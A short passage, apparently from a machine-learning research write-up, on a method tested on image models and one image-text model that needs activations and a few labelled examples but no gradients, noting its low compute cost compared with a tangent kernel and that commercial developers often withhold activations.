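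The experiments covered image models and one model that combines images with text. The method needs activations and a few labelled examples, but no gradients or training data, so applying it to a large language model would take much less computation than computing a tangent kernel. However, developers of commercial models often do not provide access to activations.
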